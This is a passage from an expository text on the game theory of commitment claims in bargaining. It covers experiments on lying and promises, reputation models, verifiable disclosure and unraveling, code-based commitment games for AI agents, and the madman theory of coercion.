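*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) reports an experiment in which one student knew how much money each of two options would pay both players. She told a second student, who knew nothing about the payoffs, which option would earn him more, and he then chose. She could lie to steer him towards the option that was better for her. Other students chose between the same pairs of payoffs without sending a message. The last column below gives the lowest prior at which the listener would concede, calculated by applying the claim game's formula to the rate of lying.

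| Liar's gain | Listener's loss | Students who lied | Students who took the gain when no lie was needed | Lowest prior for conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 59% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 68% |

Students were much less willing to lie for money than to take it openly. In the claim game, the speaker gains 4 from a successful bluff and the listener loses 4, so the closest comparison is the two rows where gain and loss are equal. If speakers were honest at those rates, the prior the listener needs would fall from 80 percent to between 59 and 68 percent. That would not help a speaker whose listener started at 30 percent.

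Students in Gneezy's experiment lied less when the other player had more to lose, which does not fit a single fixed cost of lying. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) make this point in *Deception* and argue that guilt explains the pattern better. Hurkens and Kartik reexamined Gneezy's data and ran similar experiments. They could not reject the hypothesis that some people never lie while others lie whenever they prefer the result. Under that hypothesis, roughly four to six people in ten would never lie.

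The largest body of evidence comes from a simpler task, in which people privately roll a die or flip a coin and receive more money for reporting a better result. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with chance. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They behaved much the same whether the most they could gain was a few cents or $50, and they did not lie more when they repeated the task. Results were also very similar in nearly a dozen studies where the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter.

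That reluctance is strong, but another experiment by Abeler and colleagues is less encouraging for commitment claims. Participants drew a chip worth either £4 or £10 from an envelope and reported its value. The share of £10 chips was 10 percent in one version and 60 percent in the other. People lied more when a £10 draw was more likely. If nobody understated their draw, 39 percent of those who drew £4 lied in the first version and 67 percent in the second.

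If "I drew £10" stands in for the commitment claim, the results show how much a listener could learn from it. When 10 percent of the chips were worth £10, a report of £10 was true about 22 percent of the time. When 60 percent were, it was true about 69 percent of the time. Both figures are below the 80 percent the listener in the claim game needs to concede. At a prior of 60 percent, reaching that threshold requires 62.5 percent of free speakers to refuse to lie, and only a third did here. Reluctance to lie was weaker at the higher prior, where the listener was closer to conceding.

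Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Claiming a piece of luck looks more suspicious when that luck is rare. A simple model with a fixed penalty for lying, plus a penalty that rises with the chance that the report is a lie, reproduces their results well, while the fixed penalty alone does not. Participants also overstated their draws less when the experimenter could see the true draw, even though he could not link it to a name.

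Some of the reluctance is therefore a fear of exposure. That fear may be justified, since Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences*, found that people's willingness to punish an unfair move depended on whether a deceptive message had come before it. The chip and die tasks also leave out the listener. Abeler and colleagues did this deliberately, to isolate people's motives, so their figures don't show how often people lie to someone who is trying to gain an advantage over them.

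### Keeping one's word

Experiments on promises test whether people will keep to what they say they will do. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a game in which player A can either end it with $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusts her, B can take $14 and leave him nothing, or she can "roll", which gives her $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. A selfish B never rolls, so A should never trust her, whatever she writes to him beforehand. In the experiment, however, B's written promises to roll greatly increased cooperation.

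Their explanation is that people feel guilty when they give others less than they expected. Rolling costs B $4. If A is certain she will roll, he expects $10 on average, so her taking the $14 disappoints him by $10. If he is 80 percent sure, it disappoints him by $8. A player B who feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for each dollar of disappointment will roll if she thinks A is more than 80 percent sure. Making a promise raises his confidence, and with it her own reason to keep the promise. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repetition of the experiment under complete anonymity. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so promise-keeping does not seem to depend on being watched.

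Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, tested whether a promise itself matters, apart from the expectations it creates. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs by computer, then chose one member of each pair to make the same decision as player B, with payoffs in euros. Before the decision, he switched the partners in half the pairs. The deciding players knew about the switch and could read what their new partners had been told, but the new partners did not know about it, so a partner who had received a promise was equally hopeful whoever made the decision.

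Players who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, and 54 percent of the time when they faced someone who had received the same promise from another player. They thought both kinds of partner were about equally confident that they would roll, so disappointed expectations can't explain the gap of about 20 percentage points. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word.

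This evidence gives a listener little reason to believe "I will not back down". In these experiments, the listener wanted the speaker to keep the promise. If he resists a threat and the negotiator backs down, he gets more than he expected, so she has not disappointed him and has no reason to feel guilty. Loyalty to a promise gives her no reason to carry out the threat either, because he would happily release her from her promise.

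Even welcome promises are not always reliable. Charness's students in Barcelona broke most of theirs in the prisoner's dilemma. Their promises were only marked slips, whereas Vanberg's students wrote their own messages, which may have made them more likely to keep their word. Lundquist and colleagues (2009) found in *The Aversion to Lying* that freely worded messages led to the fewest lies and the most efficient outcomes.

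### Bargainers who talk first

Bargainers who can speak freely have also done better than theory allows. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an item, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both submit sealed bids, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The buyer has a reason to bid below their value, and the seller above theirs. In the best equilibrium, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and they realize about 84 percent of the possible gains.

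Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let pairs communicate before bidding in a game of this type. Pairs who talked, especially face to face, captured more of the gains than the equilibrium predicts, often by settling on a single price that both then bid.

This shows that costless talk can help people a lot when both want a deal, but not that they believed each other's stated limits, because two people can agree on a price of $50 without either revealing how much further they would have gone.

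### Whether a bluff counts as a lie

Reluctance to lie would matter less in a negotiation if people did not think of bluffing as lying. Battigalli and colleagues note that in many situations people do not suffer when they lie. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani exclude bluffing in poker from their definition of deception, because a player who hides her cards leaves her opponent with a vague belief rather than a false one. A negotiator who declines to name her limit does the same, but if she says she cannot pay more than $16,000 when she can, she is making a false statement.

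Whether a negotiator feels she is lying when she falsely says "I can't go any higher" probably depends on how both sides understand the words. If everyone treats them as a customary way of saying "I would rather not", she can say them with a clear conscience even when she is free to go higher. She then has almost no reluctance to make the claim, so the listener is very unlikely to concede because of it.

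The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but under the official commentary, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily fall outside that category. In a 2006 opinion, the association's ethics committee considered a lawyer whose client's board has authorized a higher settlement than the lawyer is offering. The lawyer may still say that the client does not wish to pay more, but not that the board has formally rejected any higher figure.

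"I cannot" may be harder to say falsely than "I will not". Abeler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a promise is true when someone makes it. A speaker who is still free to concede therefore need not feel that she is lying when she says "I will not". But if she says that her board has voted against a higher offer, she knows whether it has.

A listener can use this difference by asking for particulars, such as who imposed the limit and when. A free speaker with scruples may then retreat from "I cannot" to "I will not", or to something vaguer, while a bound speaker has no reason to. But unscrupulous speakers can invent the particulars, and when the prior is 30 percent, the listener is right to resist if as few as 11 in every 100 free speakers invent them.

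## Reputation for telling the truth about commitments

A speaker who expects to make the same claim again has a reason to be truthful even if lying doesn't trouble her. If a listener catches her bluffing, others may ignore her later when she really is committed.

Suppose one speaker plays the claim game repeatedly, with a new listener each time. In each round she is bound with probability p, whatever happened before. An agent who negotiates for many clients is in roughly this position, because only some clients leave her room to retreat. Every listener knows her record and believes her unless she has been caught bluffing before.

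While listeners believe her, an honest speaker gets 5 when she is bound and 1 when she is free. If p is below 0.8, listeners who have caught her bluffing resist whatever she says, so she gets 0 when bound and still 1 when free. Being caught therefore lowers her payoff by 5 in every later round in which she is bound, an average loss of 5p per later round. A successful bluff gains her 4.

Let δ be the weight she gives the next round compared with the present one. One point in every later round is then worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). If d is the chance of exposure, honesty pays when

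4 ≤ d × [δ/(1 − δ)] × 5p.

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, exposure costs 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, so honesty pays if d is about 0.30 or more. The table gives the lowest sufficient chance of exposure for other values:

| Chance that she is bound | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None is enough | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

A speaker who rarely has a real commitment gains little from being believed, so she will tell the truth only if her lies are almost certain to be exposed or she cares a great deal about future payoffs. Reputation also keeps her honest only if listeners are willing to believe her at the start, because otherwise she has no credibility to lose.

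### Bluffs that nobody tests

Bluffs are hard to detect because a listener who believes one concedes, and the round ends before anyone learns whether the speaker would have backed down. If every listener believes her, the probability of detection, d, is zero within the bargaining itself, and she should bluff whenever she can.

Evidence from outside a negotiation can expose a negotiator's false claim of commitment. A colleague may talk, the minutes of a board meeting may surface, or the negotiator may tell someone else something that contradicts the claim. Such evidence can also mislead. If a board truly forbids a higher offer but relents a week later, its negotiator looks much like one who was bluffing.

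Otherwise, some listeners have to resist. When a listener resists, a free speaker backs down, which exposes her bluff, while a bound speaker collides with the listener, which proves that she told the truth. If listeners resist a claim with probability r, then d equals r. Resistance lowers the average gain from a bluff to 4(1 − r) and reduces the value of being believed in the same proportion. These effects cancel, so listeners still have to resist about 30 percent of claims.

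But if she always tells the truth, a listener who tests her claim by resisting it gets 0 instead of 1, while later listeners benefit from the test. Someone who will never meet her again has no selfish reason to test her claim.

Listeners will test her for their own sake only if she sometimes bluffs. At p = 0.3 she has to bluff in 10.7 percent of the rounds in which she is free, the same rate as with lying costs. In one equilibrium, she bluffs that often and listeners resist 30 percent of her claims. When she is bound, she wins a concession 70 percent of the time, and collisions occur in about 9 percent of rounds instead of 30. The risk of exposure has the same effect as a lying cost of 2.8. She has a 2.2 percent chance of exposure in each round, though, so she loses her reputation after 45 rounds on average. Listeners average 3.5 throughout, the same as if they ignored her.

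### Trust built in order to be spent

A speaker can also exploit a good record by bluffing in a round with unusually high stakes. The gain from bluffing grows with that round's payoffs, but the loss from exposure stays at 13.5. Once the stakes are more than about 3.4 times the usual size, bluffing is worthwhile even if exposure is certain.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes how people come to trust a speaker whose motives they don't know. She can show that she is reliable only through her actions, so she becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. An unfriendly speaker has a reason to do this too, since trust gives her more to exploit later. The theory also describes when it is in her interest to exploit that trust. A long run of accurate statements may therefore come from a friend or from an enemy who is waiting until she has enough to gain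 from a lie.

A listener can trust such a record too quickly. Suppose he thinks the speaker is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who bluffs half the time when she is free to back down. Each time she admits that she can back down, the odds that she is always truthful double, so after four admissions he is 94 percent sure of it. That is enough for him to concede to her next claim when p is 0.3. But a patient opportunist who understands his reasoning will also make the four admissions, and she loses nothing by making them if he would have resisted her in those rounds anyway.

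He learns more when she admits she could back down even though he would have believed her if she had said she couldn't. That admission means giving up 4, and an opportunist would make it only if she expected a larger reward later. So he can infer little about what she will do when the stakes are high from her record in small matters, or from the days when nobody believed her.

A known last round also undermines reputation. The speaker has no reputation left to protect in that round, so the listener ignores her claim. She then has nothing to protect in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. Reinhard Selten found the same unraveling in a game where a chain store faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can restore reputation.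 If competitors think the store might prefer a price war, even a store that doesn't will fight early entrants to keep them thinking so. This builds a reputation for toughness, which depends on how the store has acted, not on whether it has told the truth.

### Threats between states

Scholars of international relations have mostly studied reputations for toughness, which they call resolve. A government can show little resolve and still be honest. For example, one that says it won't defend an island, and then doesn't, keeps a clean record for truthfulness. If it later threatens to defend a different island, its record gives no reason to think it is bluffing. A government that makes a threat and then backs down damages its reputation for both resolve and honesty.

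The political scientist Anne Sartori argued that honesty makes diplomacy effective. In her account, a state admits that it won't fight over lesser issues so that others will believe it when it cares more. According to Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), her 2005 study of militarized disputes between 1816 and 1993 found that diplomatic messages could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the sender had already made them credible through the costly use of force. Collisions serve the same purpose in the claim game because they are the only rounds that prove a claim true.

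Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also trace credibility to the future gains from an honest record, and ask whether that record belongs to the country or to its leader. If it belongs to the country, a leader's bluff hurts her successors. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove her once she is caught bluffing, since a new leader starts with a clean record. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

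In the claim game, accountability helps keep a leader honest. A leader who keeps her post after exposure loses 1.5 per round. If she also loses the post and everything she would have earned there, her loss rises to 2.2 per round, and the chance of exposure needed to keep her honest falls from 30 percent to 20. But the country as a whole avoids the loss by replacing her. For that reason, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that the power to replace a leader and erase her record weakens the incentive to protect it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the person who decides to bluff also bears the loss.

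Renshon and colleagues tested whether reputations attach to countries, leaders or both. They ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries A and B and one about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. They measured reputation as the difference between the chance that a country will stand firm now if it stood firm before and the chance that it will if it backed down before. Respondents drew large inferences from past behavior even when a different leader had been in charge. The inference was stronger when the same leader was still in office, and this added effect was about half the size of the country's effect. The leader's own record mattered more when respondents learned that she had more influence over foreign policy.

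### Critics of reputation

Other scholars doubt that governments interpret each other's past actions this way. According to Renshon and colleagues, Snyder and Diesing found in 1977 that statesmen constantly believed others were judging their resolve, but found little evidence that statesmen judged opponents by their conduct in earlier crises. Mercer argued in 1996 that observers form a reputation only when they attribute an action to a country's character rather than its situation. Press concluded in 2005 that leaders assessed an opponent's power and interests without relying on its past actions.

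If the critics are right, the term 5p in the formula shrinks toward zero, because an exposed bluff would do a government little harm in the next crisis. The magazine War on the Rocks has published both sides of the dispute. *When the world's at stake* argues that the record of American coercive threats doesn't fit the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. *What American Credibility Myth?* replies with the case of Saddam Hussein, who saw the American withdrawal from Lebanon after the deaths of marines as a sign of weakness. Later American decisions, such as the removal of peacekeepers from Somalia in 1993, strengthened his belief that the United States wouldn't risk heavy casualties to overthrow him.

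Renshon and colleagues give reasons why archival research might miss the effect. Officials seldom write down what everyone in the room takes for granted. Past actions may work by changing beliefs about an opponent's interests, so a historian sees only the interests. A government that expects a bluff to hurt it badly may also avoid the crisis. These are reasons not to treat the null findings as final, but they are not evidence that reputation works. The surveys are direct evidence, but they come from people imagining a crisis rather than officials in one. Saddam's case shows that at least one leader consulted the past, but he judged what the Americans had done, not whether they had kept their word.

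### Private threats in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter's experiment used a version of the chain-store game. Eight entrants in turn decided whether to challenge a defender. One defender in three was strong, meaning she earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. A weak defender earned 160 by giving way and 70 by fighting. Entrants didn't know which kind of defender they faced, but they could see how she had responded to earlier challenges.

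After five repetitions without messages, defenders had to tell each entrant whether they would fight if he entered. Only that entrant saw the message, so a defender who broke her word left no record of the lie. The message concerned a plan, but unlike in the Pittsburgh chicken games, some speakers really would fight, so the experiment comes closer to testing commitment claims. Theory predicts that every defender will threaten and the threats will change nothing.

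Defenders did threaten, in 91 percent of cases. The table shows how often entrants then challenged them:

| Situation | Without a threat | After a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant | 83% | 38% |
| Second entrant, after the defender had fought the first | 26% | 12% |
| Second entrant, after the first had stayed out | 100% | 52% |
| Later entrants, after the defender had backed down | 95% | 85% |

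Once the analysis accounts for the same people deciding repeatedly, only the differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. Threats stopped deterring entrants after the second round. By the later rounds, entrants were slightly more likely to challenge a defender who threatened than one who did not, and by then they could judge her by her past actions.

Threats also seemed to affect the people who made them. In the first round, weak defenders fought about 16 percentage points more often than the same people had without messages, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Among those who had already backed down once, 17 percent fought after a threat, compared with under 3 percent without messages.

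Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed an entrant that the defender understood the game. This fits another of their results. In theory, the first entrant should stay out even without a message, because even a weak defender gains by fighting early. The 83 percent who entered were making a mistake, which the threat may have corrected by reminding entrants that the defender had later entrants to deter. On that reading, the message worked by pointing to her interest in a tough record, and entrants learned little from it about whether she was weak.

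The evidence is thin, with 16 people in each role, all of whom played without messages first. Tingley and Walter found little change over the earlier repetitions, so learning is an unlikely explanation, but the messages may have carried extra weight because they were new. In a companion paper, *Reputation Building in International Relations* (2011), they varied the number of entrants and found that people generally do build reputations when the game repeats.

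Neither experiment tests a reputation for honesty, since no entrant could see whether a defender had lied. An ultimatum experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), which Tingley and Walter summarize, comes closer. The same pairs bargained repeatedly, and players could lie about what they would get if the talks failed. Lying improved their results in the short run, but their partners later punished them for it. Duffy and Feltovich's later chicken experiment offers similar evidence, since announcements of firmness were most reliable when the next listener could check the speaker's previous announcement.

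### Names, records and fresh starts

Croson's bargainers could punish a liar because they met her again. When every listener is new, they can punish her only if a record of the lie reaches them and she still goes by the same name. If only half of her later listeners hear about an exposed bluff, she loses at most half as much from it. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the chance of exposure needed to deter bluffing then rises from 0.30 to at least 0.59.

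She may also be able to drop the name and take a new one. If a new identity costs her f and listeners trust newcomers, exposure never costs her more than f, however long she expects to go on bargaining. If half of all bluffs are exposed, f must be at least 8 to keep her honest, which is twice what a bluff earns. An established law firm would lose far more than that by giving up its name, but an anonymous seller can open a new account for almost nothing, and the operator of a software agent may be able to start over just as cheaply.

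An organization can distance itself from its record without changing its name. Renshon and colleagues describe how American officials in the 1950s considered the possibility that the Soviet leadership had begun to discredit Stalin after his death to win respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past". Firms can do something similar by sending a new negotiator. Renshon and colleagues argue that observers should attach a reputation to whoever has most influence over the decision. A listener who follows that advice and hears "my board won't let me" will ask about the board's record as well as the negotiator's.

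Listeners can also discourage fresh starts by refusing to believe newcomers for their first T rounds. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, this probation lowers a speaker's discounted payoff by 13.5 × (1 − 0.9^T). To deter bluffing, it must last 4 rounds if every bluff comes to light, 9 if half do, and 42 if only 30 percent do. Honest newcomers serve the same probation, and in three rounds out of ten they are truly bound, say so, and collide with a listener who has good reason not to believe them.

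## What an unproven claim is worth once proof is possible

A newcomer who is bound could avoid a collision by showing the listener what binds her, such as a contract or the minutes of a board meeting. Economists call such evidence verifiable information. It differs from cheap talk because a speaker can produce it only if what it shows is true. When such evidence can exist, a listener should also treat speakers who offer only their word differently.

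Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the basic argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a house seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $160,000, $170,000, $180,000, $190,000 or $200,000, and a letter from her lender would prove the figure. The higher the buyer thinks that price is, the more he offers.

If nobody shows a letter, the buyer assumes the average limit, $180,000. Sellers with limits of $190,000 and $200,000 do better by showing their letters. The average among the silent sellers is then $170,000, so the seller with a limit of $180,000 shows hers too. That lowers the average to $165,000, and the seller with a limit of $170,000 follows. Only sellers with a limit of $160,000 stay silent, so the buyer can infer a silent seller's limit. Economists call this process unraveling.

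In the claim game, unproven claims lose their credibility in one step. A bound speaker who proves that she is bound gets 5 for certain, and an unproven claim can never get her more. When all bound speakers show their proof, only free speakers make unproven claims. The listener therefore resists every unproven claim, even if 99 percent of speakers are bound. There are no collisions, and the outcome is the same as if he could see who was bound.

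The argument assumes that every bound speaker has proof and can show it at no cost. It also assumes that the listener understands the proof and knows that bound speakers have it. The first assumption is especially demanding for a claim of inability. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she meets a certain standard, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Likewise, a speaker can't prove "I cannot back down" just by holding firm. She needs outside evidence, and even that may be incomplete. Schelling's house buyer could show the seller his bet, but he couldn't show that he had no second contract cancelling it.

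### When only some speakers have proof

Suppose that a share r of bound speakers have proof and show it. The unproven claims then come from the other bound speakers, who make up p(1 − r) of everyone, and from free speakers, who make up 1 − p. After an unproven claim, the listener's posterior is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

Without any proof, a listener with a prior of 90 percent concedes to everyone. The table shows what happens as more bound speakers can prove their claims:

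| Bound speakers with proof (r) | Listener's belief after an unproven claim | His response to it | Collisions | Speakers' average payoff | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Concedes | None | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 82% | Concedes | None | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 78% | Resists | 36% of meetings | 2.80 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 64% | Resists | 18% | 3.70 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 0% | Resists | None | 4.60 | 1.40 |

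The listener's response changes when r passes about 56 percent (5 − 4/p in general). Above that, bound speakers without proof get 0 instead of 5, although their honesty and their own position haven't changed. The damage is greatest just past this threshold, where about 40 percent of meetings end in a collision. Better proof then reduces collisions, but bound speakers who still lack it continue to get 0.

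The possibility of proof harms those who lack it only when p is at least 0.8, because the listener would then believe words alone if proof were impossible. If p is 0.3, he resists unproven claims anyway, so proof helps those who have it without hurting the rest.

Even with a prior of 90 percent, speakers may not show their proof. If nobody shows any, the listener concedes to everyone, so no speaker gains by showing hers. When r is 80 percent, he still concedes to unproven claims as long as fewer than 69 percent of the speakers who have proof show it. But a speaker who sees even a slight chance of resistance will show hers, and each one who does gives the listener more reason to doubt those who don't.

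Speakers as a group can therefore be worse off when proof is possible. Even if every bound speaker has proof, speakers overall average 4.60 instead of 5. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of games in which the speaker does not prefer a fully informed listener. In some equilibria, she does worse with evidence she could disclose than with none.

Bound speakers without proof lose less when free speakers are reluctant to lie. Suppose r is 80 percent and each lie lowers a free speaker's payoff by 2, as in the earlier model of lying costs. Among speakers without proof, the prior that a speaker is bound is now 64 percent, and 45 percent of free speakers lie. The listener concedes to half of the unproven claims, so bound speakers without proof get an average payoff of 2.5.

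Proof that is too burdensome to give has much the same effect as no proof. In the claim game, a bound speaker who is sure to meet resistance would give up as much as 5 in payoff to prove her claim. If she would have to give up more than that, perhaps because proof would breach a confidentiality agreement, she makes the claim without proof and looks the same as a speaker who has no evidence.

The listener may also be wrong about how many bound speakers have proof. If he believes that 80 percent do when only 20 percent do, he resists unproven claims even though 88 percent of them are true. Resisting gives him an average payoff of 0.61, while conceding would have given him 1. The result is similar if a speaker shows him a contract he cannot understand and he treats it as no contract.

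### When a listener can assume the worst

Unraveling requires the listener to have a sensible worst case to assume when a speaker withholds something. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) identifies when players who can certify facts before a game will reveal everything. Its analysis depends on which types of speaker would want to be mistaken for which others.

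In the claim game, free speakers would like to be taken for bound ones, but a bound speaker would lose by being taken for a free one. A listener who hears anything short of proof can therefore assume that the speaker is free, so no speaker gains by being vague. Hagenbach and colleagues call this attributing the message to a worst-case type, meaning a kind of speaker that no other possible sender of the message would want to be taken for.

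Full disclosure also requires each speaker to have evidence that distinguishes her from anyone who would like to pass for her. When r is below 100 percent, the claim game does not meet this requirement, because some bound speakers have no evidence that a free speaker couldn't also show.

In other disputes, the listener has no worst case to assume when the speaker offers no proof. Suppose a general's weak flank is either on the left or on the right. Whichever side it is on, he wants the enemy to think it is on the other. Neither assumption is more sceptical than the other, so the enemy learns nothing from his silence.

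Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, tested games of both kinds, representing the speakers' incentives as a graph. Speakers disclosed everything when their interests matched the listener's and otherwise sent vague messages. Listeners did worse, and speakers better, when the graph had loops like the general's. A non-equilibrium model fitted most of the data, so people did not behave as the full unraveling argument predicts.

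### Listeners who are not suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about receivers' actions were accurate on average and they withheld information accordingly.

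Such trust stops the unraveling partway. In the house example, suppose the buyer always takes a silent seller's limit to be $175,000. Sellers with limits of $160,000 and $170,000 then don't show their letters. Their average limit is $165,000, so the buyer overestimates it by $10,000.

In the claim game, too little suspicion hurts the listener but protects honest speakers who lack proof. Suppose p is 0.9 and r is 80 percent, but the listener thinks only 40 percent of bound speakers have proof. He then puts the chance that an unproven claim is true at 84 percent, when it is actually 64 percent, and concedes. He gets 1 from each speaker who makes an unproven claim, when he could have averaged 1.79 by resisting. Bound speakers without proof get 5 instead of 0, and the 18 percent of meetings that would have ended in a collision end in a deal.

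Feedback is unlikely to correct a negotiator who believes an unproven claim, because he won't test it. Jin and colleagues did not study commitment claims, and a negotiator who hears "I cannot back down" may be more alert than a student who is told nothing. Still, their result suggests that an unproven claim will often keep some force when in theory it should have none.

### A listener who will not look

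A listener may refuse to look at a speaker's proof, even if it is perfect. In the claim game, where chance decides who is bound, refusing gains the listener nothing, because he does better when he can see who is bound.

Refusing to look at proof can benefit the listener if speakers are able to bind themselves on purpose. Suppose that free speakers can do so before the meeting at almost no cost and obtain proof of it, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. If the listener looks at proof, every free speaker will bind herself, and he will get 1 each time. If speakers know that he never looks, a free speaker has no reason to bind herself, because doing so would only cause a collision. The only bound speakers he meets are then those bound by chance. If p is 0.3, he resists everyone and averages 3.5. Refusing to look is better for him whenever p is below 0.8. This policy harms the speakers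 bound by circumstance, who collide with him even though they hold proof that they told the truth.

Refusing to look at proof discourages speakers from binding themselves only if they expect the listener to keep refusing when a speaker arrives with proof in an envelope. By then she is either bound or free, and looking can only help him, since conceding to a bound speaker gets him 1 instead of 0. "I never look at such documents" is therefore a commitment claim too, and speakers have the usual reasons to doubt it. He could make it true by sending a representative who must reject any offer above a fixed price, but he would then have to prove to speakers that he was bound.

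### Proof that reveals too much

A speaker may also withhold her proof because it would reveal other information that hurts her. Minutes showing that the board has forbidden a higher offer may also show that it will reconsider next month, or that it is desperate for a deal. If she would lose more from revealing this than she would gain from being believed, she is in the same position as a speaker without proof.

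*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes such a case, adapted from a model of war. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. The first offers a split, and if the second rejects it, they fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the first does not. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point, and the first country could then attack it.

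This example shows why the inspectors stay out. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country has a 20 percent chance of having a strong army. A strong army wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong second country and 0.2 to a weak one. If the first country offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, and the first country averages 0.68. So it offers 0.2, and there is a 20 percent chance of a war that destroys 0.2 of the territory's value.

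If a strong second country admitted inspectors, the first would offer it 0.6, just enough to prevent a war. The second would gain nothing from this offer and would lose something when the first attacked its weak point, so it prefers to fight. The weak point creates the same loop as the general's flank.

An inspector whom both sides trusted could report the army's strength and nothing else. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a solution that needs no such person, in which each side submits a binding rule that can respond to the other side's rule. The second country's rule might admit inspectors only if the first country's rule grants 0.7 to a strong opponent and forbids an attack on the weak point. A strong country that admits inspectors on these terms gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rules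 of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it.

Each rule's action depends on the other's, which is circular. The basic version avoids this by having each rule check whether the other side submitted one particular expected rule. If so, both sides disclose and carry out the agreed split. If not, the rule discloses nothing to the other side and punishes it. This check also rejects a rule that would behave identically but is worded differently.

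Their second version uses computer programs that simulate each other. To stop the simulations from continuing forever, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and a shared random signal makes the programs do so at the same time. This gives a cheat a small opening. If u is the largest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

which is about 2 percent of u when ε is 1 percent, and 11 percent when ε is 5 percent.

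Each side still has to show that the program it has shared controls its behavior, and the program's code may expose the information it is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the rules allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the environment deletes its contents. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor AI systems are currently transparent enough. The proposal also would not help a speaker who is bound but cannot prove it, because it requires both sides to be able to make binding commitments that the other can inspect.

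## Claimed madness and loss of control as coercion

A speaker with no contract or board minutes to show the listener can still claim that her own state of mind commits her, for example by saying "I cannot control what I will do." If the claim is true, she is a bound speaker in the claim game, because she will hold out against resistance even though backing down would be better for her.

The idea is much older than game theory. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, a review of James Boys's history of the strategy, quotes Machiavelli's view that simulating madness can be very wise. The modern version comes from lectures on coercion that Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. Ellsberg thought a blackmailer could make a threat plausible in several ways. He could bind himself, put up a forfeit that he would lose if he retreated, or leave the victim unsure what a rational person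 in his place would do. He could also appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. A second lecture that month, *The Political Uses of Madness*, discussed Hitler at greater length.

Writers on the subject often credit Schelling as well, but according to a letter in the journal Inference, he recommended ambiguity, not irrationality. Schelling did remark that it doesn't always help to be fully rational and in control of one's country, but he proposed a threat that leaves "something to chance". For example, a government might send warships so close to an opponent's that neither side could rule out an accident. Its claim would then be "I cannot control what will happen", which can be true even if the speaker is sane. If a collision would leave the listener at −20, as in the earlier variant of the claim game, he should concede once the chance of an accident reaches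 16 percent, even if he is certain that the speaker is sane. Unlike claimed madness, the danger is visible to him and ends when the ships leave.

### Nixon and the alert of October 1969

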